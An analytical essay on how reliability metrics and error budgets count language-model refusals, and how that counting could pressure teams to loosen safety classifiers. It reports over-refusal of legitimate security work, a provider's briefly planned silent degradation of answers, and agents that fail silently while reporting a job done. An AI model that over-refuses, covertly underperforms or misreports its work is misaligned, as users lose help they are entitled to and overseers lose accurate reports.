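# Counting AI refusals as errors: how production metrics affect safety decisions

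## What is a refusal, and what does monitoring call an error?

A refusal is a response in which a service built on a large language model, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, declines a request. Either the model itself or a separate filter may decline. Companies that run these services use software to record what happened to each request. These records are called telemetry, and dashboards summarize them in figures such as the share of requests that succeeded, often alongside a target. Refusals are hard to classify as successes or failures because nothing crashed, but the user did not get what they asked for. If a company counts refusals as failures, its engineers have a reason to make them rarer, and they may do so partly by letting the system answer requests it should decline.

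techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) recounts, with some anger, a November 2026 incident that shows the difficulty. A software engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found an oversight that one line of code would fix, but when the engineer told it to go ahead, Anthropic's safeguards stopped it. Anthropic grants exemptions for security work, but by the engineer's account, applicants must wait several business days, give up any data-retention exemption and provide an identity document, and may still be rejected. The engineer used GLM 5.3 instead, a model whose weights anyone can download, and it confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the fix.

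To the engineer, this was plainly a failure. Anthropic's safety staff might see it differently, because a request to find and fix a flaw looks much like a request to find and exploit one. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a scan of a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which may be routine defensive testing or the first step of a break-in. The dashboard records one more event, and someone must have decided beforehand how to classify it.

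### Where a refusal can arise

A request passes through several components on its way to an answer, and most of them can decline it.

Some companies route all traffic between users and the model through a gateway. Cloudflare, a network company, sells one that inspects both prompts and responses, and can block prompts before they reach the model. When it blocks something, it returns a structured error to the application, so the refusal looks like a technical fault.

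The safety classifier sits closer to the model. It is a separate model that scores requests or answers for risk and blocks those above a threshold. Microsoft runs both the prompt and the completion through a set of these classifiers in its Azure OpenAI service, and Anthropic attaches them to its recent Claude models. According to *Refusals and fallback*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, a classifier can decline before the model writes anything or stop it partway through an answer. In both cases, the developer receives a normal response rather than an error. The same page warns that harmless security work can trigger the classifier for cyber harm. This probably happened to techtipsy, whose post complains about the exemption programme for this kind of work but includes no technical trace.

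The model can also decline in its own words. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists these refusals as standard text responses, so a person or another model has to read the text to detect them. They can be hard to identify. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. Of the 3,200 responses, 77% were messages that did not comply, 21% complied fully or in part, and 2% were requests blocked by a provider's filter. The researchers judged each response by what it delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or do the reverse. 90% of the refusals were explicit, and the reader had to infer the other 10%.

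Some answers are so hedged that they give the user nothing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) calls this partial compliance. The answer contains only general information that nobody could act on, with no "I'm sorry" to signal a refusal, which creates "an illusion of compliance". Researchers mostly count such answers as refusals, though their rules differ. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply to a harmful request as a refusal if it stays on topic but leaves out the specifics. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also counts replies that offer alternatives but never address the question. Li and colleagues, by contrast, keep a separate category for responses that deliver a recognisable part of the task. Two teams could therefore report different refusal rates for the same set of responses.

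*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5, the safety document that accompanies the new model. It shows that Anthropic briefly went further than hedging. For requests about building frontier language models, the company had added safeguards that would make the model less effective without telling the user, through methods such as modifying the prompt. A customer's monitoring would have recorded the result as an ordinary answer. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It backed down after an outcry from researchers, and Fortune (2026) reported that it promised to pass flagged requests visibly to another model and give developers a reason.

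### Four outcomes

A refusal is right or wrong depending on the request, regardless of the refusal's origin. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the system should have refused and whether it did.

| | Answered | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| **Should answer** | Appropriate answer | Over-refusal |
| **Should decline** | Harmful compliance | Justified refusal |

An over-refusal, which some researchers call a false refusal, is a refusal of a request that deserved an answer. Harmful compliance is answering a request that should have been refused, and over-compliance is a system's general tendency to do this. A refusal is justified when the system's policy is to decline the request.

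The techtipsy case looks like an over-refusal, since the engineer owned the product and wanted to make it safer. Anthropic seems to accept that its cyber classifier makes this mistake fairly often. It charges for refusals that come before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, and cyber is not one of them. One could still argue that a sensible policy requires proof of ownership first, in which case the refusal followed the policy and any fault is in the policy itself.

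*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. The paper's remedy, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, is to judge the output instead of the user's apparent intent. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. An answer that withholds specifics may therefore be either an evasion or what the policy requires.

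The larger problem for monitoring is that telemetry records whether the model refused (the table's columns) but not whether the prompt was harmful (its rows). Researchers label their prompts in advance, so *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* can report the share of harmful prompts that a model answered and the share of benign prompts that it refused. Live traffic has no such labels, so a count of refusals combines over-refusals with justified ones, and a count of answers combines harmful compliance with appropriate help. A company that treats every refusal as an error scores two cells wrongly, because it penalises justified refusals and credits harmful compliance. Treating every refusal as a success also scores two cells wrongly, because it credits over-refusals and still credits harmful compliance.

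### How reliability teams count

The people who make this choice often work in site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping running services dependable, which developed at Google. It is based on three quantities.

A service level indicator (SLI) measures how well the service is doing. O'Reilly's *Constructing SLIs to Inform SLOs* gives the usual form:

SLI = (good events / valid events) × 100%

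A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator over a period, for example 99.9% over four weeks. Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines the error budget as 100% minus the SLO, so a service with a 99.9% objective may fail one request in a thousand. Engineers now apply the same scheme to AI. OpenSearch's *SLOs*, the manual for a monitoring tool, opens with the target "99.9% of GenAI invocations succeed over 28 days".

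The indicator then depends on how the team defines "succeed" and "valid" in the formula. A valid event is one that the team has decided to count. O'Reilly allows teams to exclude certain events so that they do not use up the error budget, but advises keeping such exclusions few. A team could therefore treat refusals as good, bad or invalid events. If 975 of 1,000 requests get an answer, 20 are refused and 5 crash, the indicator is 99.5% when refusals count as good, 97.5% when they count as bad, and about 99.5% when the team excludes them as invalid and divides 975 by 980.

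Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* distinguishes three ways a request can fail, but these don't settle whether a refusal is an error. A request can fail explicitly, as when the server returns a code that means "internal error"; implicitly, when the server reports success but delivers the wrong content; or by policy, when the response falls short of something the team has promised. In Google's example of a policy failure, the team has promised to respond within one second, so every slower response is an error.

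A refusal could fall under any of the three. A gateway block that comes back as an error code is an explicit error. A polite "I can't help with that" inside a successful response is an implicit error if the user should have had an answer and no error otherwise, and telling which requires the missing rows of the table. A team can also set a policy that refusals are errors, or that they are not. Calling a refusal an error is therefore a decision rather than an observation. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets*, part of the software company's public handbook, records this kind of decision. Failed web requests, crashed background jobs and whatever a team's custom indicators define as errors count against the team's budget. Engineers can log other exceptions without using up the budget. In the worked example in *Implementing SLOs*, only server errors count against the objective, and every other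 response counts as a success. A team that copied that rule would count a classifier refusal from Claude as a good event, probably without having discussed it.

### The hypothesis and the case against it

The claim that such counting weakens safety is really a chain of four links:

1. The service's monitoring records refusals as failures.
2. Those failures count against a target.
3. The team changes the system in order to meet the target.
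4. The change raises harmful compliance.

All four links have to hold, and each can fail independently. The first looks doubtful wherever refusals come back as normal responses. The second requires a target, which not every company has. In *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, McCoy and Forsgren (2020) found that 46% of the companies they surveyed used SLOs, though that figure is now six years old. On the third, they say that a company that misses its target should slow new development and put reliability work first. Google adds that unless the organisation has committed to using the error budget for decisions, the objective is just another number in a report. The fourth is an empirical question, because a team could cut refusals by correcting only over-refusals, and then the lower count would be pure gain.

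Many engineers and users would reject the framing altogether because they think over-refusal does real damage and a dashboard that leaves refusals out conceals it. Reliability engineering doctrine supports them. O'Reilly tells teams to measure from the user's perspective, with an indicator that falls when customers become unhappier, and a user who has just been refused does not care which component declined. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, also says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that Anthropic takes the risk of over-caution as seriously as the risk of harm.

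The best evidence for this view comes from computer security. In *The safety penalty*, an article for the security group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hold defenders back during an incident while their adversaries work without constraints. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on 2,390 prompts that student teams had written while defending live systems in a national competition, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Students who said they had authorisation were refused more often (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. The researchers also point out that a person can rephrase a refused question, whereas an automated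 agent may fail silently and report the job as done.

These rates need some discounting because the three models date from 2024, and the researchers detected refusals by matching phrases and included vague, unhelpful answers in the total. Current systems may do better or worse, but techtipsy's experience suggests that the problem persisted in late 2026. Campbell and colleagues fairly complain that developers' refusals are "typically framed as successful alignment".

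The rival view supports counting over-refusals, but a service can readily count only refusals. How much this difference matters depends on the traffic. In the competition data, all 291 refusals were over-refusals, so counting each one as an error would have been correct. Li and colleagues used only prompts that a standard safety taxonomy labels unsafe, so the same method would have counted almost every correct decision by the models as an error. A public AI service receives both kinds of request, and the refusal count doesn't show their proportions.

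## How do AI services record refusals today?

Whether a company counts refusals as failures depends partly on other people's decisions. Suppose a novelist asks a writing tool for a violent scene. The tool's maker has no model of its own, so it sends the prompt to a provider such as Anthropic or Microsoft, and the provider's safety classifier blocks it before the model writes anything. The tool maker's dashboard may show this as an error, as a success or not at all, depending on what the provider sends back, where the monitoring software stores it and what the dashboard's formula counts.

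### What the provider sends back

Every reply on the web carries a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, codes in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. Monitoring software can count these codes without reading the reply's content, so they are the easiest basis for an error rate.

Anthropic returns 200, the ordinary success code, when one of its classifiers declines a request. The reply contains no text, and its stop_reason field, which records why the model stopped writing, is set to "refusal". Another field names the policy area, though some refusals have no category. The novelist's prompt would probably come under "general_harms", which covers everything outside four named areas. If the tool maker had sent the prompt in a batch of requests to be processed together, Anthropic would have marked it "succeeded". Anthropic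 warns developers that monitoring based on error rates will not detect these refusals, and advises them to log refusals separately.

Microsoft treats the same event as an error. Its Azure OpenAI service blocks a prompt that exceeds the severity threshold for a risk category and returns an error that names the category, here presumably violence. The status code is 400, so the tool maker's software records a failed call. Microsoft tells developers that a block may instead appear as a response whose finish reason, the equivalent of Anthropic's stop_reason, is "content_filter". Software that checks only for errors would miss these blocks.

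OpenAI reports a refusal differently depending on whether the model or a safety system declined. OpenAI's *Class ResponseOutputRefusal*, a reference page for one of its software libraries, defines the model's own refusal as a type of output that contains the model's explanation, so it arrives inside an ordinary response. When a safety system intervenes, the developer may get an error instead. In *O1 (mini & preview) API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about some of its older models, a user reports sending ordinary code files and getting status 400 with the code "invalid_prompt" and a message that the prompt might violate the usage policy. The error's type was "invalid_request_error", which OpenAI also returns when a customer requests a service tier that their project isn't allowed to use. A program that sorts errors by type would therefore group a safety block with a wrong setting.

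Counts of another OpenAI error code, "cyber_policy", may include requests that were not themselves flagged as suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a single suspicious request may return this code if the customer has arranged for OpenAI not to retain its data. OpenAI may also suspend any customer's access to the model once suspicious activity passes a threshold, and requests made during the suspension return the same code. The suspension may cover the whole organisation if the customer has not given each of its users an identifier, so a few suspicious prompts from one person could produce thousands of errors on other people's harmless requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a similar escalation for its general classifiers, which currently focus on biology and chemistry. Repeated high-risk requests bring an error and a warning email, and if they continue for long enough,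 usually seven days, the organisation loses access.

Google also lists blocks as error codes in its Interactions API, one of the interfaces developers use to access its models. The novelist's prompt might return "safety" or "prohibited_content". The same list has codes for copyright restrictions, unsupported languages and sensitive personal information, so a total of blocked requests would include many that have little to do with dangerous content. Google gives a status code for each ordinary error but none for the blocks. When the API streams an answer piece by piece, it sends the error as an event within the stream, so software that checks only status codes might miss it.

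Smaller companies add their own variations. Blackbox AI, which offers a choice of models, returns a 403 error when moderation flags the input. Google uses the same code for an API key that lacks permission, so an engineer who saw a run of 403s might reasonably check the credentials first.

Software on the customer's side can also turn a successful response into an error. One example is LangChain, a library that developers use to build applications on language models. A test in a copy of its code hosted by Supermodel Tools covers the case where a developer asks OpenAI's model for structured output, meaning data in a fixed format, and the model refuses. LangChain then raises an exception, a signal that stops a program unless the program has instructions for handling it. OpenAI sent an ordinary response, but the developer's code receives an error. This is practical, because a program that expects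 a table of figures cannot use a refusal.

### Where the monitoring software stores it

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for telemetry, so that records from different programs can share a dashboard. It might be expected to settle whether a refusal is an error, and it has two fields that could hold one. The field finish_reasons lists why the model stopped writing, for example "stop" for a normal ending or "length" when the answer reached its size limit. The field error.type names a class of error, such as a timeout, and belongs in the record only if the operation ended in an error. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, its value should match the error code from the provider or the client library, or the name of the exception. (A span is the record of one operation, in this case one call to a model.)

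OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors* defines an operation as failed if it threw an exception or returned an error another way, such as through an error code. If the operation ended without an error, the software must leave the span's status unset.

Under this rule, Anthropic's refusal of the novelist's prompt is recorded in finish_reasons and is not an error, while Azure's block is recorded in error.type and is one. This follows each provider's own classification. If a company sent the same prompt to both providers and both declined it, a dashboard meant to compare them could show one success and one failure. It would be wrong to conclude from this that Claude was the more reliable service, because the results differ only in response format.

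OpenTelemetry's guidance leaves room for judgment, because whether a status code is an error "depends on the context". It gives the example of code 404, which means that a page does not exist. This is an error if the application needed the page, but not if it was only checking whether the page existed. By the same reasoning, a team that expects its filter to block some prompts could treat a block as the filter working correctly. Software that has more information about a particular request may set the status accordingly, but an off-the-shelf monitoring library can rarely tell whether a prompt deserved an answer.

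OpenTelemetry's Python library also has no standard "refusal" finish reason. Its five standard values are "content_filter", "error", "length", "stop" and "tool_calls". The field accepts other text, so one monitoring library might copy Anthropic's "refusal" value unchanged and another might translate it to "content_filter". A dashboard that searches for only one of the two would undercount refusals. The conventions may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* shows that the project has moved these fields to a separate repository, and TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, noted that as of August 21, 2026 the repository had no official release and was still labeled "Development".

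A refusal in the model's own words looks like any other finished answer in finish_reasons and error.type, so it can be detected only from the text. OpenTelemetry makes recording the text optional because prompts and answers are likely to contain personal information. The *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions practical guide* from OpenObserve, which makes monitoring software, advises teams to leave this recording off by default in production.

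That is sensible privacy practice, but a refusal count built from the standard fields mostly covers filters and classifiers, and misses refusals the model writes as ordinary text. This matters for the argument that refusal counts weaken safety, because if a team comes under pressure to lower such a count, it will focus on the safety classifier, regardless of how many refusals come from the model itself.

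### What the dashboard counts

Once the telemetry exists, someone has to choose a formula. Microsoft calculates the availability of Azure OpenAI like this:

Availability = (total calls − server errors) / total calls

The availability rate counts only server errors as failures, meaning responses with a status code of 500 or above. Azure's content filter returns 400 when it blocks a prompt, so the caller gets an error but the rate counts the call as a success. If the server fails on 5 of 1,000 calls, availability is 99.5% whether the filter blocks 20 of the others or 200.

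The same monitoring reference lists an older metric, Total Errors, which includes codes in the 400s as well as the 500s. On the same traffic it would show 25 errors instead of 5. Microsoft tells customers not to use it for Azure OpenAI.

Azure records blocks in separate metrics. Blocked Volume is the number of calls that the content filter rejected, and Total Volume Sent For Safety Check is the number that it examined, so a team can calculate the share blocked without using availability figures. Harmful Volume Detected also includes calls that the filter flagged but was set to let through. Of the schemes described here, this one seems to separate blocks from availability most cleanly. However, Blocked Volume counts a novelist's blocked request the same way as a blocked threat.

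*Dashboards & Dragons* (Griffith and Furino, 2025), a talk at the reliability engineering conference SREcon, describes a platform at the financial data company Bloomberg that sends requests to models on Bloomberg's own machines and to those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its sample objective is that more than 99.9% of requests succeed, and like Azure it counts any status code outside the 500s as a success. The novelist's prompt therefore counts as a success whether Claude's classifier or Azure's filter stops it. Yet the slide bases the objective on a user wanting "a successful response" from the service for each request, and the novelist did not get one in any ordinary sense. Codes in the 400s have a separate panel, so an engineer could still find the Azure block there. A disclaimer says that the dashboards are only for demonstration, so the slide is evidence of what two practising engineers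 consider a reasonable example, not of what Bloomberg measures.

*What is LLM error rate*, by the business dashboard software company Metabase, defines errors from the caller's point of view. It counts any call that didn't produce a usable completion, including provider errors, timeouts, rejections for sending too many requests, and blocks by a guardrail or content filter. (A guardrail is a check placed around a model, such as a safety classifier.) The error rate is the number of these failed calls divided by the number of requests. Metabase adds that services with human users generally aim for well under 1%, after any automatic retries and fallbacks.

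Metabase also warns against treating blocks as infrastructure failures, because a block is "a policy event, not an outage". It recommends recording blocks as a separate type, since the team that can fix a rising block rate is usually not the team that fixes servers. This is good advice, but blocks still count toward the headline figure. A manager who follows the page exactly will have a chart that separates blocks from outages and a target of under 1% that covers both, and the engineers will be influenced more by whichever one the manager asks about.

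OpenObserve makes less of a distinction between refusals and errors. Its guide lists "rate limits, timeouts, content policy rejections" under error.type and calls these the generative AI equivalent of a 500-series error. It also suggests error rate by error.type as one basis for service level objectives. A team following this advice would record a policy rejection as a kind of server failure, though it could still use the breakdown by type to separate rejections from other failures. The advice would probably have no effect on Claude's refusals, because they return a 200 status, and a monitoring library that follows OpenTelemetry's rule leaves error.type empty in that case.

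Anhaia, a working developer, takes the opposite view in *An LLM Error Taxonomy*, complaining that a single error rate, such as 4.2%, combines problems with different causes and fixes. Anhaia sorts failures into six classes: refusals, truncated answers, malformed tool calls, hallucinations, timeouts and rate limits. Only timeouts and rate limits set the span's status to error. Refusals get their own label and alert, so that the team would notice if they doubled after someone edited the model's instructions. Anhaia argues that marking refusals as errors would pollute the error rate that the scheme is meant to clean up.

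The article's sample code shows how hard this is to do across providers. It labels a response a refusal if the finish reason is "content_filter" or "safety", or if the text begins with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with". Anthropic's finish reason is "refusal" and its text is empty, so the code labels the novelist's refusal "ok" unless another program translates the value first. Azure's block arrives as a 400 error, and the code for failed calls handles only timeouts and code 429, so the block gets no label. Anhaia offers the phrase matching only as a starting point, and a developer could fix both gaps in a few lines. But a team that copied the code as published would see a refusal rate of zero for the two cases traced here and might assume it was accurate.

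The table applies each definition to the novelist's prompt, including definitions written with another provider in mind.

| Recording scheme | Claude's classifier declines (status 200) | Azure's filter blocks the prompt (status 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own reply | Success | Error |
| Azure availability rate | Success | Success |
| Azure Total Errors (older metric) | Success | Error |
| Griffith and Furino's sample objective | Success | Success |
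| OpenTelemetry's conventions | Success | Error |
| Metabase's error rate | Error | Error |
| OpenObserve's guide | Error, but only if someone fills in error.type by hand | Error |
| Anhaia's sample code | Success | No label |

The novelist has the same experience in every cell. Schemes that count only codes in the 500s never include the refusal, while Metabase's always does, because it counts any response that gives the caller nothing usable. Both approaches are sound for their purpose: on-call engineers want to know about broken servers, which they can fix, and product managers want to know how often people leave with nothing. Problems are more likely when a team uses one number for both purposes or doesn't know which kind it has.

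### Refusals that turn up somewhere else

Even a team that never counts refusals as errors may count the delays that safety checks cause. Griffith and Furino also show a speed objective that requires 99.9% of requests in a day to produce their first piece of text within half a second. Safety checks can use up that time. If OpenAI suspects a user of violating its policies, it may hold back a streamed answer while it runs additional checks. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users of ChatGPT and its other products that a check can make a response slower than usual even when the answer eventually arrives. On a dashboard like Griffith and Furino's, that delay would count against the speed objective. An engineer trying to meet the objective could end up questioning a safety check without ever seeing a refusal count.

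Fallback models can also reduce the number of refusals recorded. Anthropic lets developers switch on a fallback, which sends a declined request to another Claude model. If that model answers, the final response has an ordinary stop_reason, and the original refusal appears only in a marker at the handoff and in a list of attempts. Under OpenTelemetry's rule, software likewise should not record an error on an operation that recovered from it and finished properly. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. No model declines those messages, so a long conversation on a sensitive subject may leave one refusal in the telemetry instead of a dozen.

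The refusal count can also rise for reasons unrelated to the classifier's strictness. If the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the original refusal to the developer. An increase caused by heavy traffic would then look like the effect of a stricter classifier, and a team could loosen its safety settings in response to a capacity problem. Anthropic advises making sure that the fallback model has enough capacity for the expected number of refusals.

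### How common is each practice?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from documentation, which shows that published definitions conflict and that at least two monitoring software vendors tell customers to count policy blocks as errors. It doesn't show how many teams do so, and none of the vendors reports what share of its customers follow its definition. Vendors also have some interest in defining errors broadly, because this gives their dashboards more to show. McCoy and Forsgren's survey was published two years before ChatGPT and provides no evidence on how companies classify refusals.

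These formats allow a rough guess at which refusals teams count. A team that relies on default settings and looks only at server errors will probably not count refusals from any of these providers. A team that counts every failed call will count Azure's prompt blocks and some of OpenAI's, but not Claude's. Counting refusals from every provider takes deliberate work, such as reading finish reasons or sorting the text of answers. So some teams seem to count refusals by accident and others by choice, while many don't count them.

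One incident provides a small piece of evidence about what a provider does in practice. On July 29, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) on its public status page. It classified the incident as degraded performance, applied a mitigation and declared all services recovered within an hour and a half. "invalid_prompt" is the code that the forum user received for a prompt flagged under the usage policy. OpenAI did not give a cause, so the extra errors may have had nothing to do with safety, and if a filter had suddenly begun to reject harmless prompts, fixing it quickly was right. But OpenAI did treat a rise in a code that can indicate safety blocks as a reliability problem. If a filter instead stopped blocking prompts that it should block, the error rate would fall, and an alert for elevated errors would not detect the failure.

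## What happens to an error budget when refusals are charged to it?

The effect of charging refusals to an error budget depends mostly on how many requests the service ought to decline. An invented example shows how. Suppose a writing tool receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks and has an objective that 99.9% of them succeed, so its error budget is 1,000 bad events. The traffic looks like this:

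- 5,000 requests are harmful, meaning that the tool's policy is to decline them. The safeguard declines 4,500 and misses 500, which the model answers.
- The other 995,000 are harmless. The safeguard wrongly declines 995 of them, or 0.1%.
- 500 of the harmless requests fail for technical reasons, such as a crashed server.

Whether the tool meets its objective depends on how the team classifies the 5,495 refusals.

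| Convention | Bad events | Valid events | Indicator | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal is bad | 5,995 | 1,000,000 | 99.40% | 600% |
| Every refusal is good | 500 | 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 50% |
| Refusals are excluded | 500 | 994,505 | 99.95% | 50% |
| Only over-refusals are bad | 1,495 | 1,000,000 | 99.85% | 150% |

The differences are large when converted into downtime, though they look small as percentages. Four weeks contain 672 hours, so a 99.9% objective allows about 40 minutes of total outage. If every refusal counts as an error, the safeguard's 4,500 correct decisions use as much of the error budget as three hours of total outage.

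### Why fixing over-refusals is not enough

Suppose the team counts every refusal as bad and improves the safeguard until it never declines a harmless request. That removes 995 bad events, but the 4,500 justified refusals and 500 technical failures remain. The total is then 5,000 bad events, still five times the budget.

The technical failures use half the budget, so the tool can meet its objective only if refusals fall to 500. Even if all 500 are justified, the model then answers at least 4,500 harmful requests, up from 500, and the share of harmful requests the safeguard catches drops from 90% to 10%. Fixing every technical fault would help only a little, because the budget would then cover 1,000 justified refusals and the model would still answer 4,000 harmful requests.

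A better safeguard lowers the indicator. If it caught all 5,000 harmful requests and made no extra mistakes, the indicator would fall from 99.40% to 99.35%.

The general formula for the refusal rate is:

r = hd + (1 − h)f

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of harmful requests that the safeguard declines (the detection rate), and f is the share of harmless requests that it declines (the false-positive rate). The term hd is the rate of justified refusals, and (1 − h)f is the rate of over-refusals. In the example, r = 0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.001 = 0.005495, or about 0.55%.

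Let b be the error budget as a share of requests, which is 0.001 for a 99.9% objective. Justified refusals alone exceed the budget whenever

hd > b

Once correct refusals alone exceed the error budget, the team cannot meet the objective by making the safeguard more accurate on harmless requests, because that reduces only false refusals. If the safeguard detects 90% of harmful requests, this happens when more than one request in 900 is harmful under a 99.9% objective, or more than one in 90 under a 99% objective.

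The tool also misses its objective when only over-refusals count as bad, but the team can then meet it without answering any more harmful requests. It needs to cut over-refusals from 995 to 500, which seems realistic. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the company's classifiers against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) raised refusals on harmless queries by 0.38%, while the newer version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. The 0.38% is uncertain, since Anthropic had described the rise on production traffic as not statistically significant.

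If these were the writing tool's false-positive rates, 0.38% would mean 3,781 over-refusals and 0.05% would mean about 498. With the 500 technical failures added, the lower rate would keep the tool within budget by about two events. If every refusal counted as bad, the tool would still have about 5,498 bad events after the same improvement, far over budget.

### The opposite fault

Counting every refusal as good creates a different problem, because a tool that declined all 1,000,000 requests would score 100% as long as whatever declined them never crashed. If the team excluded refusals instead, no valid events would remain and the indicator would be undefined.

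A milder version of this could happen by accident. Suppose a faulty update makes the safeguard decline 100,000 harmless requests. If every refusal counts as good, the score stays at 99.95%, and if refusals are excluded, it slips to 99.94%. Users who complain about over-refusal are right that a dashboard using either method doesn't show their problem. If over-refusals are the only refusals counted as bad, the score drops to just under 90% and the team notices the problem.

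However, none of the four conventions would reveal that the safeguard had stopped working. If the team switched it off, the model would answer all 5,000 harmful requests and the only bad events would be the 500 technical failures. All four conventions would then give 99.95%. Even under the fairest convention, where over-refusals are the only refusals counted as bad, removing the safeguard would raise the score from 99.85%. An indicator that also counts harmful answers as bad events would fix this. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes something similar, charging policy breaches to an AI agent's error budget.

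### What follows a missed objective

A poor score affects safety only if people act on it. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a sample that Google published for an imaginary mobile game, shows what a team might commit to. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the game is back within its objective. The only exceptions are security fixes and P0 issues, the highest class of bug, for which everyone drops their other work. Thurgood says the halt is not a punishment. Changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, so a team that stops making them can expect fewer failures.

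If the writing tool counts every refusal as bad, though, waiting won't end the freeze, because harmful requests keep arriving and the safeguard keeps declining them. The team could not release another ordinary feature until it weakened the safeguard, changed the definition of a bad event or lowered the objective.

A team could reasonably use the exception for security fixes to release a stricter safety classifier during a freeze, although Thurgood's policy, written for a game, doesn't specify whether this would qualify. But the new classifier's refusals would still count against the budget, which would prolong the freeze.

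Two other rules in the policy would also draw attention to refusals. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget (200 bad events for the writing tool), the team must review what went wrong in a postmortem, with at least one P0, or top-priority, action to address the root cause. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must put a P0 item in its plan for the following quarter. Refusals use about 550% of the writing tool's budget, so a team that counted them as a class of outage would have to make them a top priority in that plan.

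The policy allows some exceptions. A team may keep working on features if the budget was used up by users outside the objective's scope, such as penetration testers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, or by misclassified errors that affected no users. One could argue that justified refusals fit either description, but it is difficult to prove which refusals were justified because ordinary telemetry doesn't label them. Under Thurgood's policy, disagreements about the calculation go to the chief technology officer.

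What a team should do is less clear when another company's model refuses. Google describes two views of a missed objective that another team's service caused. Some think the team should carry on because its own system was not at fault, while others think it should freeze changes anyway, which Google thinks will make users happier. Thurgood also requires reliability work when a postmortem reveals an opportunity to "soften a hard dependency", meaning to make the product less reliant on something it cannot run without. Adding a second model provider is a sensible way to do this when the first provider's servers crash, but it also gives a harmful request that the first provider correctly declined another chance of an answer.

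A careful team might avoid this conflict. Google says that the people responsible for an objective should first agree that they can meet it under normal circumstances. Its worked example rounds measured performance of 97.123% down to an objective of 97%. The same method would give the writing tool an objective of 99%, down from its measured 99.40%, and its 5,995 bad events would fit easily within the budget of 10,000. The conflict seems more likely when a team copies 99.9% from an ordinary web service, or starts counting refusals as errors after setting its objective.

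### When a safeguard looks like an outage

Engineers usually hear about a problem well before the four weeks are over. Many teams use alerts based on the burn rate, which Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines as how fast a service uses its error budget relative to its objective:

burn rate = error rate / (100% − SLO)

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. At 10, a 30-day budget lasts three days. Google suggests paging an engineer to act at once if the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over one hour or 6 over six hours, and opening a ticket to be handled in working hours if it exceeds 1 over three days. Google also recommends checking a shorter window, such as the last five minutes for the one-hour alert, so that alerts stop soon after the problem does.

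If every refusal counts as an error, the writing tool has a burn rate of about 6 on an ordinary day and uses up its four-week budget in under five days. A ticket would always be open, and small fluctuations would be enough to page someone.

A wave of attacks would set off the faster, one-hour alert. The tool receives about 1,500 requests an hour, of which about nine normally count as bad. The alert fires at roughly 22, so 13 extra blocked prompts would trigger it. One persistent person could send that many. The engineer on call might well want to know about an attack, but the alert would look the same as one about failing servers, and the quickest way to silence it would be to let the prompts through.

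Small services are even more sensitive. Google calculates that a service with 10 requests an hour and a 99.9% objective is allowed only seven failures in 30 days. If refusals count as failures, a novelist working on one violent chapter could use up all seven in an afternoon.

A new safeguard would also look like an outage, except that the errors would continue for as long as the safeguard was in use. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately cautious safeguards that triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, and an older Claude model answered the affected queries, so this does not mean that 5% of requests failed. But a 99.9% objective allows only 0.1% of requests to fail. If a team counted safeguard triggers as failures and they affected 1% of its requests, its burn rate would be 10.

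Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes another increase that the company expected. Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic was already blocking some requests it knew were probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

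On a dashboard that counts refusals as errors, such a release would appear as a change followed immediately by a jump in failures. Because changes cause most outages, an engineer would have good reason to undo it. They could not tell from the error rate alone whether the classifier was broken or working as intended. Counting only over-refusals would not fully solve this, because the requests in the safety margin are mostly harmless, so refusing them would still count as failure. Counting those refusals seems fair to the users. A company that wants a wide margin could accept a looser objective and explain why.

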